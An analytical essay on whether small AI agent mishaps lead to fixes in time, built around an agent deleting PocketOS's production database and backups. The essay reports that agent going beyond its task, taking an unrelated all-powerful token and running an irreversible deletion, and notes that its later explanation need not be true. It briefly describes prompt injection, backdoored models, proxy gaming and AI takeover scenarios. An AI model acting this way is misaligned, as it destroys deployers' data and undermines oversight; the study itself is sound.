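# Whether costly minor AI agent failures prevent catastrophic ones

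## What a small AI agent failure costs, and who feels it

An AI agent is an AI system that completes tasks by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending messages or moving money. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that an agent can search files, write code, use login keys and contact outside services. A chatbot leaves a person to act on the text it produces, but an agent's wrong guess can do damage before anyone has read it. Agents have already deleted company data, overstepped their instructions and entered systems without permission.

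Some people who follow these failures think the losses are useful, because they push companies into safe habits while agents still do fairly modest work. Others think the danger will rise with the number of agents in use, because companies compete, outsiders bear losses, and people increasingly tolerate small failures. Before comparing these views, this section examines one failure and whom it harmed.

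### Parties, mishaps and catastrophic accidents

The developer is the company that trains the AI model. The tool maker, which may be the same company, builds an agent product on a model. The deployer is the business or person that sets the agent to work and gives it access to files, accounts and passwords. A third party is someone harmed by the agent who neither sold it nor chose to use it. A paying customer of the deployer can be a third party if the customer had no say in whether the deployer used an agent.

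A mishap is a minor agent failure that does real damage, but little enough for someone to repair or pay for. A catastrophic accident does more damage than the responsible firm or its insurers can pay for, and the agent causes it without aiming to gain power. This definition excludes scenarios in which an AI system tries to take control, which raise different questions. The line between a mishap and a catastrophic accident depends on ability to pay, so it varies with the size of the firm. A loss that a large software company could pay from cash in hand might put a small one out of business.

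### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to run reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one those firms depend on. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS rented its servers from Railway, a cloud host.

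Most of what the public knows comes from two interested parties. PocketOS's founder, Crane, posted his account on X the next day (*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*), and Abdelwahab, a Railway engineer, replied the following Tuesday (*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The two accounts agree on the sequence of events. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* classifies the parties much as above, except that it lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic together as alleged developers.

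The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with login details. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave full control of the account. The agent used it to delete the volume with one request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds.

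Railway's API required no confirmation to delete the volume. If someone had deleted it through Railway's dashboard, Railway would have held it for 48 hours and allowed an undo, but the API command skipped that delay. The deletion also erased the backups, because Railway kept them with the volume. Railway had noted in its documentation months before that wiping a volume deletes all backups. The newest copy Crane could reach was three months old.

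Crane wrote that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab answered for Railway that it offers narrower ones, and that PocketOS ended up with the widest because the creation page made the right choice hard to see. Railway's reference page, *Public API*, supports part of each claim. It lists tokens that reach only one workspace, or only one environment of one project, but apart from a separate scheme for third-party apps, it describes no way to limit a token by type of action. A token limited to staging could not have touched the production volume, but one limited to production could apparently still have deleted it, even if it had been created only to manage domains there.

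Crane afterwards asked the agent why it had done this. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken its own safety rules. This reply, which many headlines called a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model generates such an explanation after the event and the explanation need not match what led to the command. The rule quoted in the reply forbids destructive commands in *git*, the program developers use to track versions of their code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule as quoted may never have covered it. Crane's broader complaint that instructions in a prompt can influence a model but cannot stop it still holds.

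### How much data came back

Readers could conclude from the coverage that PocketOS permanently lost three months of bookings, or that it lost nothing. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover data from recent months. As late as 4 May, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) described significant gaps after the recovery. But Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back up with all its data.

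The dates explain most of the conflict. When Crane wrote his post on Saturday 25 April, the three-month-old backup was all he had, and he was rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Two days later he announced that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces the message, and Farrant (2026) reports the same confirmation in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. Railway had kept "disaster backups" at another site in case of hardware failure, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable on screen. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, PocketOS worked from the old backup until Railway recovered the newer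 data, which took two days. Techzine doesn't mention the recovery. Chandler repeats Crane's description from the Saturday, alongside a statement from Railway's Sarah Bedell that the company had restored the data.

There is a small doubt about whether Railway recovered the data from the hours just before the deletion. Tom's Hardware says Railway restored the data "apparently in full", while PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says it recovered "a more recent backup", which might have missed the last entries. Even so, the permanent loss was far smaller than the first reports suggested.

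*AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, puts the outage at 30 hours, as do several news reports, but the service may have been down for less. Crane used that figure for the time he had waited without a clear answer from Railway, and he said in the same post that his customers were operating again on the old backup. Bedell told Chandler that much of the delay occurred because a support engineer believed someone was already working on the ticket.

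### What changed, and who had paid

Railway acted within days. Deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, and Railway also delays the deletion of backups. Railway wrote in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, that it shipped the new delay after seeing this case. Abdelwahab also promised to take another look at how users choose a token. But the account-wide token still exists, and in August 2026 Railway was still warning users that wiping a volume deletes its backups and advising them to export separate copies.

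Less is documented about the other two companies. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Good Morning America referred to new guardrails at Cursor, but the Railway post it cites describes changes to Railway's own service. Crane admitted one mistake, keeping a production key on a company computer. He told ABC News that the incident had not changed his overall stance on AI, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

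| Party | What it lost | What it could have fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (developer) | Bad publicity; no other reported loss | Train the model to ask before irreversible steps and to leave unrelated credentials alone |
| Anysphere, maker of Cursor (tool maker) | Bad publicity; no other reported loss | Block destructive commands in software until a person approves them |
| PocketOS (deployer) | A weekend of emergency work; recent data for two days or more; billing records to reconcile | Keep the production token out of the agent's reach; store its own backups elsewhere |
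| Railway (cloud host) | Staff time; public criticism from a customer | Delay API deletions; limit tokens by type of action; separate backups from the data |
| Car rental firms (third parties) | A Saturday without records of arriving customers; hours of manual work | Very little, beyond keeping their own copy of bookings |
| People renting cars (third parties) | Arrived to find that the firm had no record of them | Nothing |

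Crane did not put a figure on the damage, but he said he had contacted lawyers. According to the published accounts, the companies with the most control over the agent's behaviour lost the least, while the rental firms, which had no control over it, spent a working Saturday dealing with the consequences. Railway falls somewhere in between. Its system carried out the deletion, a customer was blaming it in public, and it made the quickest repair.

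### Five conditions for a useful mishap

For a mishap to make a catastrophic accident less likely, five things have to go right:

1. The loss falls on someone able to prevent the next one.
2. People who could act on the failure see it.
3. They understand what caused it.
4. Their fix also reduces larger accidents, as well as repeats of the same small one.
5. The fix comes before the stakes rise.

If any of these steps fails, the larger risk stays about the same. Companies can also make agents safer without a loss to prompt them, for example by testing, but these steps concern only what the losses themselves achieve.

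Crane's post about the PocketOS deletion spread widely and led at least one stranger to change their practice. In a thread on Railway's forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a user describes adding an extra layer of backup after reading it. Another Railway customer had lost a database volume on or about 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, with less publicity. In the thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard. The reply has no exact date, but its wording suggests that it predates Railway's rule change. Nothing in the exchange points to an AI agent. Both losses involved the same defect, which Railway fixed after the PocketOS case made headlines. Publicity is the obvious explanation,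 but it is hard to be sure because Bedell told Chandler that the platform improvements Railway was discussing with Crane were already in development.

People understood only part of the cause. A legal commentary on Mondaq lists four failures: a token with too much authority, no confirmation before deletion, backups stored beside the data, and no human approval for irreversible steps. Crane's list of demands is similar. All of these concern the agent's surroundings. Abdelwahab's only explanation for why the agent responded to a login problem by looking for a password and deleting a volume is that an agent works from an interpretation of its task, and that interpretation can drift. This explanation would fit many failures and gives an engineer little to repair.

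Some fixes carry over to larger accidents better than others. A 48-hour delay rescues deleted data, but it does nothing about a payment that has gone out or a message that someone has read. Tokens limited by type of action would help in all of those cases, but Railway has yet to build such limits into its ordinary tokens. The fixes were similarly limited after a March 2026 mishap that Chandler describes. An agent called Claude Code deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club, a course platform, while trying to remove duplicates it had created. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within a day, and the founder, Alexey Grigorev, then added more backups, daily restore tests and protection against deletion. These precautions are sensible and make the next deletion survivable, but they don't change the agent, which is just as likely to take a drastic step somewhere that has no backup.

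A few days is fast for a repair, but agent deployment was advancing too. Crane says Railway was promoting a connector for AI agents the day before the deletion. Abdelwahab writes that many of Railway's users now arrive through an agent, and that their range of experience is much wider than the company designed its platform for. In Crane's view, the industry connects agents to live systems faster than it builds safeguards for those connections.

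The main views differ over which of these links hold. People who expect small failures to bring fixes in time think that enough of the loss reaches companies able to act, and that what those companies learn applies to bigger systems. People who expect the danger to grow doubt that enough of the loss reaches those companies, that the lessons apply to bigger systems, or that fixes can keep up with deployment. A third group thinks the first link fails, and that too little of the loss will reach developers and deployers until the law makes them pay more for small failures than they do now.

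## The view that costly small failures bring fixes in time

Some people expect minor AI accidents to help prevent catastrophic ones because weaker AI systems come before stronger ones, so the less harmful failures should come first. An early statement of this argument appears in *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019* (2019), a discussion on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers debate their work. One participant asked why anyone thought people could learn to make very capable AI safe by trial and error, since that means tolerating several failures. The participant guessed that developers might debug the system in a sealed environment, or that other AI systems might police the ones that went wrong. Someone replied with a much simpler reason. They expected people to see lesser failures with the same underlying cause before any that threatened humanity's survival, and wrote,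 "We'll notice this, understand it, and fix the issue."

The answer almost certainly came from Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. He made the same argument in an interview on 6 August 2019, which the research group AI Impacts published as *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He said that AI systems would fail in survivable ways first and that people would learn from those failures. He also expected the disagreement predicted in the forum comment, over whether researchers would fix the cause or only treat the symptoms.

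Shah's "extremely rough" guess was that advanced AI had a 90% chance of not causing human extinction by working against people, even if those now worried about the long-term future did nothing more. His main reason was that he expected AI to develop gradually. As evidence that researchers respond to problems, he said that a great deal of research followed once someone noticed AI systems treating people unfairly. Companies kept deploying the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example therefore supports his claim that researchers work on a problem once they notice it, but it doesn't show that they solve it before the systems spread. Shah told AI Impacts that historical case studies, or studies of how AI researchers handle problems, could change his mind.

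Shah was discussing AI systems that pursue goals of their own, so his argument needs adjusting for accidents. He thought an AI system would almost certainly have to deceive people to cause extinction, which could keep the early signs hidden. His argument is stronger for accidents in this respect, because an agent that deletes a database by mistake isn't trying to conceal anything. But Shah also expected developers to be careful because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. That reason doesn't apply to a catastrophic accident, which could ruin thousands of strangers while the worst the developer would face is bankruptcy.

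Someone on the forum replied that very capable systems would have different kinds of problems, so smaller versions might not appear first. They accepted that trial and error could work if every such problem first arose in a survivable form, but saw no argument that it would. Another exchange in the same thread described how a problem could emerge only in stronger systems. Developers often train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A weak system may behave well under a fairly good proxy, while a stronger one finds unintended ways to raise its score. A participant more hopeful about learning from experience answered that decision-makers would recognise the pattern from earlier cases, such as recommender systems that pursued clicks, and would want good reason to think it wouldn't recur. That participant conceded that this could not justify more than 99% confidence.

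### Accidents as engineering evidence

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, another discussion site, has defended learning from accidents by comparing AI with aircraft. The contributor thinks accidents are useful mainly because they give engineers a real failure to study in detail, try to reproduce under controlled conditions and design countermeasures against. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates aircraft accidents in this way. In the contributor's view, the political will to make aircraft safe already exists, and investigators add knowledge that nobody could have gained by reasoning alone. The contributor thinks people who talk about "warning shots" in AI misunderstand this benefit, because they usually mean accidents that alarm the public or politicians into acting.

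Society could stop AI development permanently, pause it until AI is safe, or muddle through, fixing problems as they turn up. The contributor argues that a permanent stop would take something like a totalitarian state to enforce, and that a pause until AI is safe is an illusion because researchers cannot learn enough without seeing the systems in use. The contributor therefore calls muddling through the best bet, while admitting that it comes with no guarantees.

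The comparison shows how a failure could be informative even if the developer loses nothing. But it also depends on two things that may be missing for AI agents: a general determination to fix the problem and an investigator with access to the evidence. After the PocketOS deletion, the public had to rely mostly on the accounts of two companies that blamed each other. The dismissal of a pause is also too quick, because there are many options between desk research and general release, including trials in which few people use a system and the developer can switch it off.

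### OpenAI's iterative deployment

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, makes a similar argument for iterative deployment, its policy of releasing models in stages and studying what happens. *How we think about safety and alignment*, which the company published in early 2025, describes progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, as continuous. If progress came in one sudden leap, developers would have to treat even modest systems with great caution, as OpenAI did when it initially held back its early language model GPT-2. Because it sees progress as continuous, the company argues that the way to make the next system safe is to "learn from the current system". It also argues that deployment gives society time to adapt.

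OpenAI has offered some evidence for this view. It began selling access to its language models in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most and that it had found gaps in existing tests. It also said that basic safety research made the models more useful commercially, which would give a developer a reason to do some of this work even without an accident.

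*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more direct case. OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained to work on long tasks, and the model failed in ways that tests before deployment had not caught. OpenAI suspended access. Before restoring limited access, it built new tests from the failures, trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control. OpenAI reports that improvement on the new tests led to safer behaviour in production.

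This is close to what Shah predicted, and it supports the claim that use reveals things testing misses. But the case is unusually favourable, and OpenAI is reporting on its own success. OpenAI suffered the failures itself, and it had built the model, could see what the model had done, and could retrain or withdraw it. A business can do much less if it buys an agent from a tool maker that rents the model from a developer. The evidence also comes from limited internal use, so it supports cautious trials more than wide release.

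Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the 2025 statement soon after it appeared. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of rewriting its own history and of favouring release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. People can value the lessons of deployment without agreeing that developers should release a model unless someone proves it dangerous. Under that rule, an accident will often provide the proof, which is tolerable only if the first accident is small.

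### When a company will pay for the fix

A company that knows how to prevent a failure still needs a reason to spend money on preventing it. The usual economic view is that a company takes precautions when it internalises the loss, meaning that it bears the loss itself.

Suppose a tool maker has 1,000 deployments of its agent, and each has a 1% chance per year of a mishap costing $200,000. The deployments would average ten mishaps and $2 million in losses a year. For $500,000 a year, the maker could have the agent wait for a person's approval before any irreversible command, which would cut the losses by 80%. Whether the maker does this depends on how much of the losses it bears.

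| Per year | Maker bears all losses | Maker bears 20% of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss to the maker | $2,000,000 | $400,000 |
| Maker's saving from the confirmation step | $1,600,000 | $320,000 |
| Cost of the step | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Maker's net gain from buying it | $1,100,000 | −$180,000 |

A maker buys the step if it bears all the losses, but not if it bears only a fifth of them, because $1.28 million of the saving then goes to other people. The step is equally good value for society in both cases.

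More generally, the maker buys a precaution when

$$s \times r \times L > C,$$

where $s$ is the maker's share of the losses, $r$ is the fraction of losses that the precaution prevents, $L$ is the total expected loss and $C$ is the cost. With these numbers the break-even share is 500,000 / 1,600,000, or about 31%. So someone who expects losses to bring fixes needn't claim that makers pay for all the damage. Bad publicity can also make up the difference. At a 20% share each mishap costs the maker $40,000, and the step becomes worth buying once a mishap costs it $62,500. Another $22,500 in lost business per mishap would be enough.

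Deployers could also pay for the step themselves. If they bear the other 80% of the losses, each deployment costs its deployer an expected $1,600 a year, and the step would save $1,280 of that. The maker could charge $500 more per deployment, which would cover the whole cost of the step and still leave deployers better off. This works only if deployers know roughly how large the risk is and can tell a safer product from a riskier one. Third parties can't make such a bargain, because they aren't buying the agent. The car rental firms in the PocketOS case, for example, had no contract with Cursor.

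Growth in the number of customers can also give a maker an incentive to make the repair, and this may be the best economic argument that fixes will come in time. If the $500,000 pays for a fixed team of engineers, the losses grow with the number of customers but the cost of the team doesn't. A maker that bears 20% of the losses saves $320 per deployment, so the step pays for itself at about 1,563 deployments. The argument fails if the main cost is losing customers who dislike the interruptions and switch to a rival, because that cost also grows with the business.

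### Hanson on agency failures

The economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect losses to stay in proportion as AI systems become more capable. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* replies to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who fears that AI systems will pursue easily measured goals so effectively that people gradually lose control of society. Hanson draws on the economics of agency, in which an agent is anyone you pay to help you, human or otherwise. When you can't see everything an agent knows and does, the agent can extract extra pay. You may also get less than you wanted, a problem economists call agency failure.

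Hanson finds it plausible that these losses grow roughly in line with the activity, so that people who do twice as much through agents and get twice the value also lose about twice as much to agency failure. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when, for example, more of the agent's actions are hidden, results are noisier, or agents can coordinate more easily. He says they have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Economists typically model agents as perfectly rational and still predict modest losses. He imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers to run the kingdom, and doubts that the child would do worse on average by choosing more capable ones. He thinks the burden of argument falls on anyone who believes AI is radically different.

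Hanson gives a reason to doubt that losses will suddenly jump out of proportion. If they don't, people would have time to respond, though he doesn't claim here that mishaps bring fixes. He makes a related point about growth, that the vast majority of innovation has historically been small, incremental and spread across many industries.

Even if Hanson is right, proportional losses still grow. The confirmation step in the example leaves a fifth of the original damage, so a fivefold rise in deployments would bring the total back to $2 million a year. Keeping total losses level would require repeated further fixes. Proportional scaling also describes the average, which can hold steady while the worst single accident becomes far larger. The theory also covers little of the harm to outsiders, because agency failure is a loss to the person who hired the agent. Hanson doesn't rely on this argument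 alone, since he has separately proposed expanding liability for some AI harms.

A comment under Hanson's post describes a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson that tested directly for agency problems in AI systems. In a simple online shopping task, agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the objectives of the person they were working for. This confirms that the economic framework applies to AI agents, but testing two models, both now old, on one task can't show how losses grow with capability.

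### What the view has to assume

Shah, OpenAI and Hanson all rely on capability growing gradually, but even gradual growth could outpace repairs. Whether fixes come in time depends on how much more people entrust to agents in the time it takes to notice, understand and fix a failure. Railway changed its deletion rule within days, whereas in Shah's fairness example deployment continued during the research.

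The small failure must also share a cause with the large one. A confirmation step that stops an agent from deleting one company's database would also stop an agent at a shared supplier from wiping a thousand companies' records, because both accidents begin with an irreversible command. It would do little to prevent a large accident that builds up from many ordinary actions, each of which a person would have approved.

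Finally, a company that can prevent the next failure has to bear enough of the loss. In the worked example the threshold is 31% of the loss, but a real company's threshold could be much higher or lower depending on what the fix costs. The PocketOS deletion offers only partial support, because the quick repair came from Railway, which could not change the agent. If other mishaps follow this pattern, they will lead companies to fix the systems around agents sooner than the agents themselves.

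## The view that competition and habit let the risk grow

Some people expect the danger to rise even while companies fix one failure after another with quick repairs like Railway's. They think organisations get used to failures they survive, and that a company that slows its agents down for safety can lose customers to one that doesn't. They also expect agents to become so useful that almost any single loss will seem worth accepting.

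### The Challenger O-rings

The best-known study of how an organisation gets used to danger concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. The fault was in the O-rings, rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping between segments of the booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for a case in which an organisation had broken its own rules, and the official report seemed to describe one. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she changed her mind after reading the original records, which showed that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and consistently followed it.

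Engineers couldn't monitor the O-rings during a flight, so they worked out what had gone wrong after the shuttle returned and fixed it. One fix was a heat-resistant putty that served as an extra seal. The shuttle kept coming back, so the fixes seemed to work, and NASA came to see the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. Before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, used data from earlier flights to advise against launching below 53°F, but they didn't have enough data to persuade NASA's managers. Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F.

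Vaughan used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing has yet gone badly wrong. Production pressure and poor communication contribute, but it can happen without anyone being reckless. NASA could base each decision to fly the space shuttle on a recent repair and a safe return.

This case challenges the expectation that small failures will bring fixes in time, because NASA was already doing what Shah describes. Its engineers noticed damage, looked for the cause and made repairs. The repairs made managers more confident but didn't make the seals safe in cold weather. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry after foam struck its wing during launch. The investigators, who included Vaughan, reached similar conclusions about NASA, where the habit had continued even after the loss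 of an earlier crew.

Some extra confidence after a safe return is reasonable, but it should often be small. Imagine a company that doesn't know whether its agent causes a serious loss once in 1,000 tasks or once in 100,000, and thinks the two equally likely. The agent then completes 200 tasks without a loss. The more dangerous agent would manage this with probability $0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$, and the safer one with probability $0.99999^{200} \approx 0.998$. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the company has the more dangerous agent is now

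$$\frac{0.82}{0.82 + 0.998} \approx 0.45.$$

So 200 successes in a row should lower the company's estimate only from 50% to 45%.

### The same habit with AI agents

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red that drew attention in December 2025. He argues that because a language model doesn't follow instructions reliably, the software around it has to apply security checks to its output. In his view, companies increasingly skip those checks. When a team takes a "temporary" shortcut, such as letting an agent act without a person's approval, and nothing goes wrong, the shortcut becomes normal practice, and eventually nobody remembers why the check existed. Rehberger thinks competition and the wish to cut costs make this worse.

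Rehberger worries most about attackers, who he thinks could turn small failures into very large ones. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. If a company has stopped checking its agent because the agent's own mistakes were harmless, an attacker can exploit the missing checks. Many products also depend on the same few models, so one attack may work against many companies. Rehberger imagines an attacker training a hidden behaviour into a model that makes it compromise users' computers on certain days.

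His evidence is that researchers keep demonstrating such attacks, and that companies sell agents while warning customers that the agents could compromise their systems. Companies are clearly accepting a known risk. It's less clear that they are becoming more careless, because it may be sensible to check a more reliable model less often.

Simon Willison (2025), in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, wrote that the essay addressed a worry he had held for some time. He asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. His question is partly compatible with the optimists' view, because a highly publicized and expensive failure might break the habit. The PocketOS deletion made headlines four months later, but companies learned little about attacks from it because the agent made the mistake without being attacked.

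### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event that did little or no harm but could easily have done much more. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and significantly differently only after a failure.

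Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, everyone saw the same failure data, but only one group read an extra paragraph describing near misses. Participants made daily operating decisions in a simulation and could consult estimates of wheel damage. Those who knew about the near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, but they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of how likely failure was. This suggests that they weren't simply inferring a low failure rate from a good record, as the company with 200 clean tasks might.

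The two researchers and a colleague, Matthew Cronin, later found a similar effect with floods and hurricanes. Both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. But the effect depends on how people interpret the event. A near miss can look "resilient", as if the system had coped, or "vulnerable", as if it had almost failed, according to an article on PreventionWeb. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) describes when each kind leads to complacency or to action. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* summarizes this research as finding that people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take only about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss. On that reading, reminding people that they were lucky prevents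 complacency but doesn't make them more careful.

These experiments don't show that people ignore mishaps that do real damage. Dillon and Tinsley accept that organisations appear to learn from obvious failures. The PocketOS deletion was partly a failure and partly a near miss, since it disrupted the business but Railway unexpectedly recovered the data. Another deployer could take it as proof that lost data will be recovered, or as a reason to keep a separate copy. If people usually undo an agent's errors in time, they will have many more reassuring experiences than cautionary ones.

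### What caution costs a company with rivals

A company can fully understand a risk and still be worse off if it reduces that risk and its competitors don't. In the earlier example, a tool maker with 1,000 deployments could pay $500,000 a year for an approval step that would prevent $1.6 million of its agent's $2 million in expected losses. In this version, the maker bears half of all losses, so the step is worth buying if its customers stay. The maker earns $10,000 a year from each deployment before accident costs, and it has one rival of the same size. If only one of them adds the step, 5% of its customers get tired of approving commands and switch to the other.

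| Change in the maker's yearly profit | Rival adds the step | Rival doesn't add it |
|---|---|---|
| Maker adds the step | +$300,000 | −$190,000 |
| Maker doesn't add it | +$450,000 | $0 |

The maker earns more without the step whatever its rival does, and the rival faces the same choice. So neither adds it, although each would earn $300,000 more if both did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With these numbers, a maker that added the step alone would lose its whole gain if about 3% of its customers left. The argument depends on customers disliking the interruptions more than they value the protection. If they preferred the safer product, competition would push both makers to add the step.

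Anthropic has changed a safety commitment partly for competitive reasons. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards once a model passed certain capability levels, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy also included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

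Anthropic (2026) gave a longer explanation in its announcement, which doesn't mention the pause commitment. It had hoped that a model crossing one of its thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also thought that one company alone might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. It cited a RAND report that called the highest level of security for model weights, the files that make up a trained model, "currently not possible".

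Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes regular risk reports and safety goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads this as replacing firm barriers to release with arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable. He adds that the requirements had already changed somewhat when they were inconvenient. If he is right, habit may have contributed to the change as well as competition.

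The same announcement contains evidence for the other side. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons. It did so alone and at what it considers a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's original one. So companies will sometimes copy a rival's caution, at least when they can afford it. The commitment that Anthropic dropped, by contrast, could have halted its main business. The case is also weak evidence of how a developer responds to a mishap, because no agent failure prompted the change.

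### When benefits grow faster than losses

An early 2025 Alignment Forum post by a researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how people might come to accept a steady run of accidents. In this scenario, which the researcher calls "catastrophe through chaos", agents regularly make mistakes, and safeguards catch many of them. Some of the rest cause economic damage, and a few kill people. Developers compare these accidents with those of self-driving cars and say that the benefits outweigh the harm. The researcher thinks they would be right about those early systems. But each success makes it seem reasonable to release the next, more capable system, and no single failure is bad enough to justify stopping.

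Suppose an agent earns its deployer $50,000 a year and causes $2,000 in expected mishaps, for a net benefit of $48,000. If its successor earns $100,000 and causes $6,000 in mishaps, losses have tripled but the deployer is $46,000 better off. Suppose the successor also has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion accident. The expected cost of that accident is $100,000, more than the entire net benefit of $94,000. But 1,000 such deployments would still have about a 90% chance of getting through the year without one, and the agent would then look profitable from their records.

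The researcher presents this as the most likely path if AI ends in catastrophe, but also considers good outcomes plausible. The scenario includes war and AI systems that seize power, so only part of it concerns accidents. One reader objected that a single incident in which AI killed dozens of people would be enough to raise the alarm. The same reader admitted that the politics would be hard to predict, because French voters have accepted the risks of nuclear power while German and Italian voters have not.

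### Why an accident might not lead to political action

Governments could remove the competitive problem by requiring every company to take the same precautions. Many people in AI safety hope that a "warning shot" will push governments to act. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025) that confusion is more likely. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive care patients, with the news arriving one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and lawyers look for whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has lost interest, and the next such story worries people less because they've heard it before.

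Elmore thinks an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She therefore wants campaigners to educate the public before any disaster. Some readers thought she had attacked a weak version of the idea. One pointed out that political scientists have evidence that shocks can make new policy possible, and that the release of ChatGPT prompted a burst of policy-making, although little of it lasted.

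*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a warning has to be sudden, because people adjust to harm that grows gradually. It compares two cyberattacks that didn't involve AI agents. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, which made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021 an attack on the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier, led the company to shut its pipeline, and the resulting queues for petrol got the White House involved. The authors also expect some AI disasters to increase demand for AI, since companies will offer it as the best defence against attacks that use AI.

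Both pieces are mainly about AI systems that could cause human extinction. Their points about blame and gradual change apply at least as well to agent accidents, which may be scattered across many businesses and look like ordinary software faults.

### Companies that did respond

The obvious objection is that companies do react to losses. Railway changed its deletion rule within days, and OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff until it had better safeguards. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of NASA, whose engineers found out exactly what had gone wrong after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1. Six of the seven Apollo spacecraft later sent to land on the moon succeeded. So people who expect the risk to grow have to show that companies' responses fall short in ways their theory predicts.

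If competition is the problem, companies will probably adopt fixes that customers barely notice and avoid those that slow the agent down. Railway's 48-hour delay fits this prediction, because a customer loses little by waiting two days for unwanted data to disappear. It is weak evidence, though, because the delay was also a good fix, and Railway may have chosen it for that reason. A tool maker that kept an unpopular approval step for a year, while a rival sold a similar agent without one, would count against the theory.

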